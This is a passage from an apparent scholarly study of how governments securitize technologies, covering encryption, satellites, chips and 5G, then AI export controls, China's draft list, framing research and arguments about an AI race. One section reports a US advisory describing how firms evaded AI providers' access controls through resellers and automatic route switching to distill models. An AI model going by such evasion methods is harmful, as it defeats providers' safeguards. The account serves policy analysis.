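Her point about Gates makes Meijer's account more precise by focusing on who holds the deciding offices. It also helps avoid circular reasoning, because an analyst can check what a defence secretary has said in public before the policy is decided, rather than infer which coalition was stronger from which policy won.

Meijer did not expect the hawks to regain so much influence. In *Power and Plenty in US-China Strategic Competition* (2016), a summary of his book, he wrote of the "hopelessness of containment". He gave four reasons: the arrangements that had replaced CoCom were weak, commercial technology was spreading worldwide, China's own abilities were growing, and there was domestic pressure for trade. In 2018 Congress passed a new export control law, and in 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips. CSIS's *A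 Seismic Shift* recounts that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead. He now wanted as large a lead as possible. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) judges that hawks prevailed for most of the period until January 2025.

Meijer was writing mainly about what the United States was able to do, and his doubts may yet prove right. Lind and Mastanduno share them, pointing out that Huawei recovered from American sanctions and developed its own operating system. They also argue that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained, and that China does not have this weakness. But Meijer's account gave too little weight to bottlenecks. If a foreign factory depends on American machines, the United States can stop it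 from supplying Huawei without a committee like CoCom.

The contest was continuing in November 2026, though the two sides were no longer easy to tell apart. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pushed staff to approve exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. A House committee released records that list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, although they do not confirm any deliveries (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Yet BIS also issued the new rule on remote access to chips. The Treasury helped write that rule, and within days Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions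 needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Officials can evidently want to sell some chips and deny others, so dividing them into two fixed camps is too simple.

The contest in Washington also explains little about Austria's decision to keep Huawei or about the Soviet weapons programme. The properties of a technology still matter too, because they determine what a control can achieve. No coalition, however many government offices its members held, could have kept encryption software inside the United States.

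### How the three claims fare

All five cases are consistent with the weak claim that strategic technologies always receive some security treatment. Each technology came under licensing or bans, which count as security treatment even under the demanding definition that excludes speeches. This is not a severe test, given how people choose such cases.

Security does not always become the main consideration for a technology. Since 2000, companies and customers have decided most of what happens to commercial encryption in the United States. Security can also dominate a technology for a decade or more and then lose that position, as it did with satellites, where it prevailed over commerce from 1999 to 2014. Today it prevails in decisions about Huawei's role in British 5G and about exports of the most powerful chips to China. In biotechnology, dangerous pathogens are tightly regulated, but there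 is a large international trade in drugs.

The claim that security control is irreversible is also false. Encryption is the clearest counterexample, and satellite sales to friendly countries are another. But some controls survived in every case, and governments brought back chip controls after a long period of relaxation. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that governments usually keep some controls and can expand them when a new rival appears. The American biological weapons programme is an exception, because the United States has not restarted it even after learning that the Soviet Union had cheated.

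Lind and Mastanduno give the best argument that controls tend to grow. Under CoCom, American officials moved from restricting products to restricting the knowledge needed to make them. A 1976 Pentagon report even favoured controlling computers for commercial use, because they would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. Politicians also had an incentive to look tougher than their opponents. But CoCom closed in 1994 even though its lists had grown, and Lind and Mastanduno expect today's controls to weaken as China adapts and allies lose patience. A future reversal would now be harder, because the 2018 export control law has no expiry date and opponents of controls cannot simply wait for the president's authority to lapse.

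### Why five cases prove less than they seem to

Eight possible causes, each either present or absent, can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Five technologies cover very few of these combinations, even counting each tightening and loosening separately. Several causes also tend to occur together. Foreign competitors, lost sales and complaints from powerful companies were all present for both encryption and satellites, so those cases cannot show which mattered most.

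The cases also influenced one another. The Clinton administration moved control of both encryption and commercial satellites to the Commerce Department in 1996, when the end of the Cold War had made it easier to relax many kinds of controls. Rivalry with China now drives policy on satellites, biotechnology, chips and telecommunications, so the current tightening in these four fields is closer to a single event than to separate ones. The influence was direct in Britain, where the American chip rule changed the official advice on Huawei.

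Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which is unusual in having had companies that led the world in most of these technologies, courts that could restrain the government, and a Congress that could overrule the president on satellites. Governments without those features may find controls easier to keep, or may have less to control. The 5G dispute is the only case here that covers several governments' decisions about the same products at about the same time, and its outcomes varied the most.

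## Security measures applied to AI, and how earlier predictions have held up

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later. Before the order, the United States had enforced its AI export controls mainly on chips and the machines that make them. The table places the main American and Chinese measures on the same scale as those for the earlier technologies.

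| Sign | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Official security language | National security memorandum, 2024; AI Action Plan, 2025; warning about distillation, 2026 | National AI plan, 2017; official reasons for the 2026 draft export controls |
| Licensing, investment screening and supplier bans | Chip licences; limits on investment in Chinese AI; the Anthropic order | Draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, with registration already required |
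| Secrecy, compulsion or state control | Classified military and intelligence work | Military programmes |

Most of the measures that bind private companies are in the middle row. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred some American investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others. Governments have also begun to exclude AI suppliers, as they did with Huawei. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025. On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, according to CISTEC, a Japanese centre for information on trade controls.

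### Plans and renamed institutes

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. He told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect American AI companies from foreign spies. He also made the government's AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies willing to let officials test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The memorandum gave orders to government departments, but companies could still refuse the tests and sell their models anyway.

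The Trump administration put more weight on commerce in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It told officials to cut regulation, speed up permits for data centres and help American companies sell packages of chips, models and software to allies. It also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for testing the most capable models for national security risks. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, most of the plan was meant to build a cumulative lead, which a government can do without restricting anyone.

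Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. That June, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and checking foreign models for backdoors.

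The new names are weak evidence of securitization, because both institutes had already been testing models for security dangers. The governments' decision to remove bias and discrimination from the institutes' work is more informative, because these are matters for ordinary politics and the institutes are the public bodies that know the most advanced models best.

### Models that can break into computers

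In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

No law required Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos. American officials discussed the model with the company, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. But Anthropic decided who could use the model, much as American licensing officials once did for strong encryption. Anthropic lacked a government's means of keeping secrets. Later that month it was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos,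 according to the trade magazine Security Management.

Opinions differed about how big an advance the model was. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told legislators in *The AI Security Landscape* that the hacking abilities of the newest models followed a long-standing trend. Anthropic, however, had thought its model unusual enough to keep from the public. New restrictions would fall on the forum's members, so they have a reason to play down any sudden jump, but the forum still called the risks to critical infrastructure credible.

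On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public. The Commerce Department's order came three days later and covered Fable 5 and the newest version of Mythos.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. Officials do not have to publish such a letter or ask for comments, as they usually would with a general rule. The department had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China the same way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees. The firm called it unprecedented to apply export controls to advanced models and to providing access to them. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled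 some models' weights, but BIS never enforced it.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied with the order (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The company said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers" (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). Outsiders had trouble judging the order because the government had not disclosed its text when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) analysed it.

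The department first let some trusted partners use the models again, then lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to steps meant to limit misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The agreement dealt with misuse by anyone, whereas the order had treated foreigners as the danger, including those in allied countries, and would have left an American criminal free to use the model. The agreement is therefore closer to risk logic.

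The order's short duration is poor evidence that security controls on AI recede. The government got something in return for lifting it, and every AI company learned that officials could interrupt a product within days of its launch.

### The warning about distillation

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many thousands of questions. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

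In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar accusations against Chinese companies that year (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, named six companies in a joint advisory on distillation (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

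According to the agencies, the companies reached American models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where requests came from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If one route was blocked, their software switched to another. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the value of the data taken this way.

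Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI distilled, though OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt that model for free. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason for caution about how much of DeepSeek's success distillation explains.

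The agencies gave American companies advice rather than orders. They recommended watching for suspicious patterns of use, sharing information about them and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Honest customers who were wrongly suspected could also get worse answers. In May, Uren (2026) had doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plans would worry Chinese laboratories. The advisory gave him little reason to change his mind, since it relied on companies to enforce their own terms of use.

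### China's draft export list

China's government has long directed AI development more openly than the American government has. Leung describes how its 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and how officials then chose companies as national champions. Much of this is industrial policy, which does not count as security treatment here, although export licensing does.

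China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added some AI technologies, including speech recognition and the personalised recommendation methods behind apps such as TikTok. But in December 2022 it proposed narrowing an entry on AI interfaces to cover only those for Chinese and minority languages, according to Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022).

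On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information networks (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). Other listed technologies would need an export licence. While the draft is under discussion, companies must already register some transfers in advance.

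The draft's controls are also limited. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreign customers use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model running elsewhere. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports exemptions for technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simpler licensing for other open-source exports. Officials say that most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

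The Chinese draft therefore protects the technology while letting companies sell the use of it. The American order against Anthropic restricted use because officials feared what people might do with the models. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. That is plausible for solar technology, where China leads and wants to stay ahead, but the proposed ban on exporting defence agents is clearly for security.

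The exemption for public technology matters because Chinese companies publish many of their best models, but the exemption may not last. In July the commerce ministry was reportedly discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The hosts of the Trivium China Podcast thought the talks could change how Chinese companies release model weights.

### Where ordinary rules still apply

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a government treating AI as something other than a security matter. It rests on the EU's powers over its single market and data protection. The Act bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for others, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These include serious cyberattacks and help with making weapons,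 which brings this part of the Act close to risk logic.

The act shows that a large group of states could regulate civilian uses of AI without first making them a security matter. It is not evidence of how European armed forces treat AI, because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China also has ordinary rules for civilian AI. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao, 2026) describes three sets of measures from July 2026 on AI ethics, agents and systems that imitate people.

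American policy on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to classify. The Trump administration encouraged companies to publish such models in its Action Plan, and OpenAI released two 13 days later. A government mainly concerned with keeping AI from rivals would probably not have encouraged this, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. But the administration also repeated the "Run Faster" argument, saying that the United States would gain influence if the rest of the world built on American models.

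Most people meet AI as a consumer product. By October 2025 about 800 million people a week were using OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the company set its price and decided most of what it could do. Disputes over such products generally go to ordinary courts, where the companies have to defend themselves in public. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books, and parents have sued OpenAI over the death of their teenage son. In a lawsuit over a secret weapons programme, by contrast, the government could ask the court to dismiss the case to protect state secrets.

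AI therefore resembles commercial encryption and biotechnology more than nuclear weapons. Governments restrict some exports, suppliers and investments, while companies, customers and civilian regulators decide most of what people build and use. The Anthropic order suggests that this could change quickly for the most capable models.

### Scoring Leung's predictions

Leung completed her thesis in July 2019, when OpenAI was a small laboratory and ChatGPT was more than three years away. She meant her predictions to be conservative. She assumed AI would follow the pattern of her three historical cases, and her predictions went against the popular ideas that AI companies had become too big to regulate and that their researchers had become a powerful political force.

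| Prediction | Result by December 2026 | Best evidence | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| More export controls | Borne out | Chip licences since 2022; the Anthropic order | Few lasting controls on software |
| More pressure on firms to serve defence | Borne out | The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic | Many firms also wanted the work |
| A split between willing and unwilling firms | Partly borne out | Anthropic's refusal of some military uses | Firms disagree about terms more than about whether to sell |
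| Less influence for researchers | Partly borne out | Google dropped its pledge on weapons | Researchers run some of the leading companies |

Leung had some warning of export controls. In November 2018 the Commerce Department had asked for comments on controlling emerging technologies, including neural networks, computer vision, speech processing and AI chips. In January 2020 it controlled only one narrow kind of software, for analysing geographical images automatically. The major controls came in 2022 and applied to chips.

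Leung expected companies to resist controls on AI software, and she expected the controls to work poorly because encryption controls had. Both predictions have held up fairly well. She was less successful at predicting what the government would control. She had given microprocessors a low score for security relevance, but they became the main target.

AI developers have come under pressure to serve defence. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026 (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*, 2026). The label is meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems,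 and officials had been expected to use it against companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

The government used a supplier ban, as it had against Huawei, on an American company already working for it. This is stronger pressure than anything in Leung's account of 2018, when the Pentagon mostly tried to win companies over by opening an office in Silicon Valley and seeking their advice.

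In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI weapons. Leung expected traditional defence contractors and less visible companies to take such work while a few famous ones refused. She cited Anduril, a defence start-up that had already joined Maven.

The well-known companies were more willing to work with the military than she expected. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Even Anthropic sold its models to the military and intelligence agencies, objecting only to particular uses. Her explanation, that companies exposed to public opinion would be more reluctant, therefore fits 2018 better than 2025. The split over terms is real, however, and had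 serious consequences for one company.

Leung argued that researchers would lose influence as companies took over funding and the government limited the movement of people and ideas. The evidence from protests mostly supports her. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Universities also face more scrutiny. In August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 of them to audit their work with listed foreign institutions, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce bureau.

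She also foresaw that the government might restrict foreign researchers through rules on "deemed exports", which occur when somebody shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. The Anthropic order restricted the company's foreign employees in this way, although only for 18 days.

But AI researchers have gained influence in ways Leung did not focus on. Former OpenAI researchers helped found Anthropic, so its limits on military use came from the top of the company rather than from a staff petition. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Skilled staff clearly had power when they agreed, though in this case they used it to bring back their chief executive. Leung had acknowledged that her forecast could fail if the research community became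 more organised.

Two of the four predictions held and none failed outright, which is a good record for seven years in a fast-moving field. The record is less impressive as a test of her model, because she set no dates or amounts and the government had already begun considering export controls and courting technology companies. A forecaster who extended the trends of 2018 would have done nearly as well on the first two predictions. The prediction about researchers was bolder because it went against the news of the time. Its result is mixed.

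### AI beside the five earlier technologies

| Technology | Origin | Who leads development | Ease of copying | Physical bottlenecks | State as customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Secret state work, then universities | Companies and academics | Very easy | None | Minor |
| Satellites | Military | Contractors and companies | Hard | Rockets and specialised parts | Large |
| Biotechnology | Publicly funded civilian research | Universities and companies | Varies; many methods are public | Few | Mainly a funder |
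| Semiconductors | Companies with military buyers | Companies | Very hard | Severe | Dominant at first, then small |
| Telecommunications | State and private networks | Companies | Hard | Few equipment makers | Modest |
| AI | Universities with military money | A few companies | Easy to copy, hard to create | Advanced chips | Small but growing |

Leung calls AI a civilian-first technology because it began as an academic project in 1956 and interested governments mainly for its economic value until about 2014, but her own history makes this less clear. From the 1960s to the 1990s, the Defense Department's research agency provided most American funding for AI. It imposed few conditions at first, and Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, said of the money that "we did what we thought was right with it". From the 1970s the agency wanted military applications. AI's origin is therefore closest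 to that of the internet, which also began with military money and academic freedom, and which the government later left largely to business.

Companies now lead AI development to an unusual degree. Amazon and Alphabet together spent $30 billion on research and development of all kinds in 2017. Leung compares this with $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems in the government's 2019 budget. By contrast, the NSA led in encryption until the 1970s, and the government financed much of the satellite industry. The government has had to ask AI companies for access to the best models, which gives it a motive both to court them and to threaten them.

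A finished model is almost as easy to copy as encryption software. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which anybody can download, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up:

10¹² × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

The model's 1,000 gigabytes of weights fit on a portable drive, but running the model is harder. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes at least eight chips (1,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 7.1). Creating the model took far more chips. A spy who stole the weights of a secret model would save most of the cost of making it, but would still need scarce hardware to offer it to many customers.

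Controls on AI therefore share the weakness of encryption controls and the strength of chip controls. Governments can slow a rival's training and limit how widely it can run its models, but they have little hope of recalling a model that has leaked or that its owner has published. Distillation adds a problem that encryption did not have, because each answer from an AI model can help a competitor train its own. Customers could not reconstruct the research behind a cipher by using a web browser.

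The government is still a small customer. The four Pentagon contracts of 2025 were worth at most $800 million combined, or 0.25% of the $320 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend that year, mostly on data centres. The government cannot steer the industry through its purchases, as it could with early computer chips, so it has more reason to use an export order or a supplier ban when it wants to change what an AI company does.

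## Presenting AI as a national threat or as a common danger

In the dispute over Anthropic's models, American officials acted first against foreigners and then against misuse by anyone. Governments can similarly present AI in general as a threat from rival states or as a danger to everybody. Researchers have studied which framing governments emphasise and whether it changes what states do.

### The language of American texts

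Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells took their 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and the *New York Times*. They searched government websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "militarization" and "regulation". Most of the codes came from securitization theory, and they added others after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

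Their clearest contrast is between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order.

| Share of all codings in the text | Commission report, 2019 | Biden's order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report has about three military codings for every regulatory one and refers to China 696 times. Biden's order has almost 13 regulatory codings for every military one.

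A similar division appears across all 25 texts: writers concerned about an enemy tended to discuss armed forces, while those concerned about a disaster tended to discuss rules. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". "Regulation" appeared with "catastrophic" 19 times and with "adversary" once.

Most of the scientific organisations presented AI as a danger to humanity, which makes their statements attempts at macrosecuritization. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, used risk logic and called for international governance. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023 was closer to threat logic because it compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

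A sample of only 25 texts can show that both ways of talking about AI exist in Washington, but not how common each is. The government documents were also chosen because they discuss security or risk, so the sample can't show how often officials discuss AI without mentioning either. Even so, two of the texts treated AI as an ordinary political issue.

The contrast between the commission and Biden is also hard to interpret. A national security commission will naturally discuss armed forces, and an order to civilian departments, rules. The documents are four years apart and come from different presidencies, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think both an institution's job and the president's politics may matter, but they call the evidence about presidents inconclusive. One of Donald Trump's first-term orders stressed protecting America's lead in AI, while another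 was mostly about trustworthy use of AI in government.

The article does not report whether a second person coding the passages independently would have labelled them the same way. The sample also ends in 2024, before Trump's second term. What a government writes in one document may differ from what it does elsewhere. Biden, for example, signed his order a year after his administration restricted exports of AI chips to China.

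### China and the European Union

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that the Chinese government presented AI as a security matter partly to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. This effort drew on old anxieties about technological backwardness and on the Communist Party's concern for its hold on power. Zeng warned that presenting AI this way could turn Chinese policy inward and damage the industry the government meant to promote.

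Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that ChatGPT's success added to Chinese officials' fears of falling behind the United States and of what an uncontrolled chatbot might do to ideology at home. They responded by regulating generative AI to preserve domestic stability. They were partly protecting the regime, and neither "national threat" nor "common danger" describes a danger to the regime very well.

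Guo and Zhang (2026) compared Chinese, American and EU policy texts from 2023 to 2025 in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They looked for pairs of words that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. In the EU texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health". In the American texts it was "robustness", meaning that a system keeps working under difficult conditions. In the Chinese texts, the word most closely tied to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability".

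Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary but regulate different things. An official who proposes cooperation on "AI safety" may therefore mean something different from what a foreign counterpart understands. But the results depend heavily on which documents they chose. "Labelling" and "identifiers" are among the most influential Chinese terms, which suggests that rules on marking AI-generated content had a large effect on the results. None of the leading American terms concerns China or the armed forces, although much of the 2019 commission's report is about those subjects.

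### Why rivalry may defeat a common danger

In his 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why states so often fail to act on dangers to all of humanity. He argued that two accounts of security compete whenever such a danger appears. One holds that humanity is under threat and states must restrain themselves together, the other that the nation is under threat and must not fall behind its rivals. No world government exists to act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. When the national account wins, each power fears the others more than it fears the common danger.

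Sears named three conditions that favour the national account:

- The balance of power between states is unstable.
- Groups at home that benefit from rivalry, such as the armed forces, have more influence than groups that speak for humanity, such as scientists.
- Political leaders believe that the rival is the more serious threat.

He examined three cases in detail: atomic energy in the 1940s, biological weapons around 1970 and AI since 2014. He also discussed others, including the ozone layer, where states did act together.

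The theory risks being circular. Sears counts an attempt at macrosecuritization as a failure if states do too little to reduce the danger. If a researcher then infers from the weak response that leaders put national security first, the explanation cannot be proved wrong. The explanation needs evidence of what leaders believed before they acted.

Hostility between states could cause both the nationalist language and the failure to cooperate, in which case better language would not help much. Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer another explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, based on atomic energy and on climate talks between 1987 and 1992. They argue that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as a lasting condition rather than a problem to solve now.

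### The atomic plan of 1946

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control is a good test for Sears, because many powerful people took it seriously. In early 1946, American officials and scientists produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposed an international body that would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. If a country seized one of the body's plants, everybody else would have an obvious warning.

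Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*). Baruch wanted violators to be punished, and no country could use its UN veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working.

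The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and agree on controls later. It also refused to give up its veto. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, and the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July while the talks continued. The plan had effectively failed by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

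*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them disagree about why the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame a combination of growing Cold War tension, governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, too much secrecy, and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

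Both explanations partly fit Sears's theory, since national fears prevailed even though many people recognised the danger. But Baruch used the language of human survival while offering terms that favoured the United States. A rival that hears such language will reasonably look at who has to give up what, and when.

Framing may also have mattered less than Sears thought. There is little sign that Joseph Stalin ever seriously considered international control, and if he was determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans proposed, rivalry is enough to explain why it failed. Nobody offered a fairer plan, which might have tested his intentions.

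The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a problem for the strongest version of the theory. As Hatz reports, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. National security reasoning therefore produced a treaty that made everyone somewhat safer. But the treaty let the superpowers keep their own weapons, so it achieved much less than Baruch had proposed.

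### How the bomb became permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) extends Sears's argument to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. In the paper's account, people disagreed in 1945 about whether the bomb endangered humanity, and Truman was only half persuaded. By the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had built alliances, military plans and whole industries around the weapons, and abolition had become much harder.

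The paper's other argument concerns who bears the risk. Nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer, but a war fought with them would be far worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year. The chance of at least one such war is then:

- Over a four-year presidential term: 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 4%
- Over a century: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A president can reasonably expect to enjoy whatever peace the weapons bring and leave office before anything goes wrong. The next president faces the same choice. Each generation may find the gamble acceptable, but people who want civilisation to last for centuries should not.

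This makes Sears's theory less dependent on language. Even a leader who sincerely worries about humanity can postpone dealing with the problem, because the benefits come now and most of the danger comes later. Defenders of deterrence would object that the benefit is large, since the great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945. They may also doubt that abolition would last, because countries would still know how to build nuclear weapons.

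The same logic could apply to AI if each new model adds a small risk and brings a large commercial or military gain. It fits less well if the main danger comes during one short transition to far more capable systems, because leaders could then expect to face the consequences themselves. But businesses and government departments are already coming to depend on AI, so the timing problem seems likely to arise either way.

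### Aschenbrenner's case for an American race

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded an AI investment firm, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the United States must build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before China does. The argument has four main premises:

1. Companies will soon build AI that can do AI research, and its work could lead to superintelligence within a few years.
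2. The first state to have superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
3. China will try to get there first, through its own research or by stealing American models.
4. A lead of a year or two would give the United States time to make the technology safe, whereas a lead of a month or two would not.

Aschenbrenner concluded that the American government would have to take charge of AI development and guard it closely. He took the danger of losing control of AI seriously, but he thought researchers could solve the problem if they had enough time. He also thought a large lead would let Washington offer China a deal from a position of strength.

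His first premise looks more plausible at the end of 2026 than it did to many readers in 2024, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. The second is still disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

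The weakest step is the assumption that the United States would use its lead to work on safety. Officials who had justified an enormous project by saying that national survival depended on winning would find it hard to slow down while China was still working. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began largely because of fear of a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American officials had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but they continued the project. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because Germany was no longer a nuclear threat.

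The third premise is also weaker than it sounds. Chinese companies are trying to make better models, but Rendall and colleagues think China's government does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, found that Chinese writers on military AI admired the American lead and talked about catching up rather than overtaking. This may not reassure American officials much, because a country trying to catch up does many of the same things as one trying to win.

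### Does talk of a race create one?

Gideon Futerman, then at Oxford, replied that Aschenbrenner's essay helped bring about the race it claimed to predict. He noted that it mentioned "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Drawing on Sears, he argued that experts had influenced how governments saw earlier dangers, and that if experts presented AI as a contest with China, it would be much harder to agree on a pause or a joint project.

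It is hard to show that one essay had this effect. China had published its national AI plan in 2017, and the United States had restricted chip exports in 2022, so the rivalry was already well under way. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Two years later, private companies still ran the leading American projects. Futerman's argument also relies on Sears's cases, and it is unclear how much the language mattered in them.

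A stronger reply accepts the case for racing and tries to show that it defeats itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. They then identify three dangers:

- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival would see the American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished.
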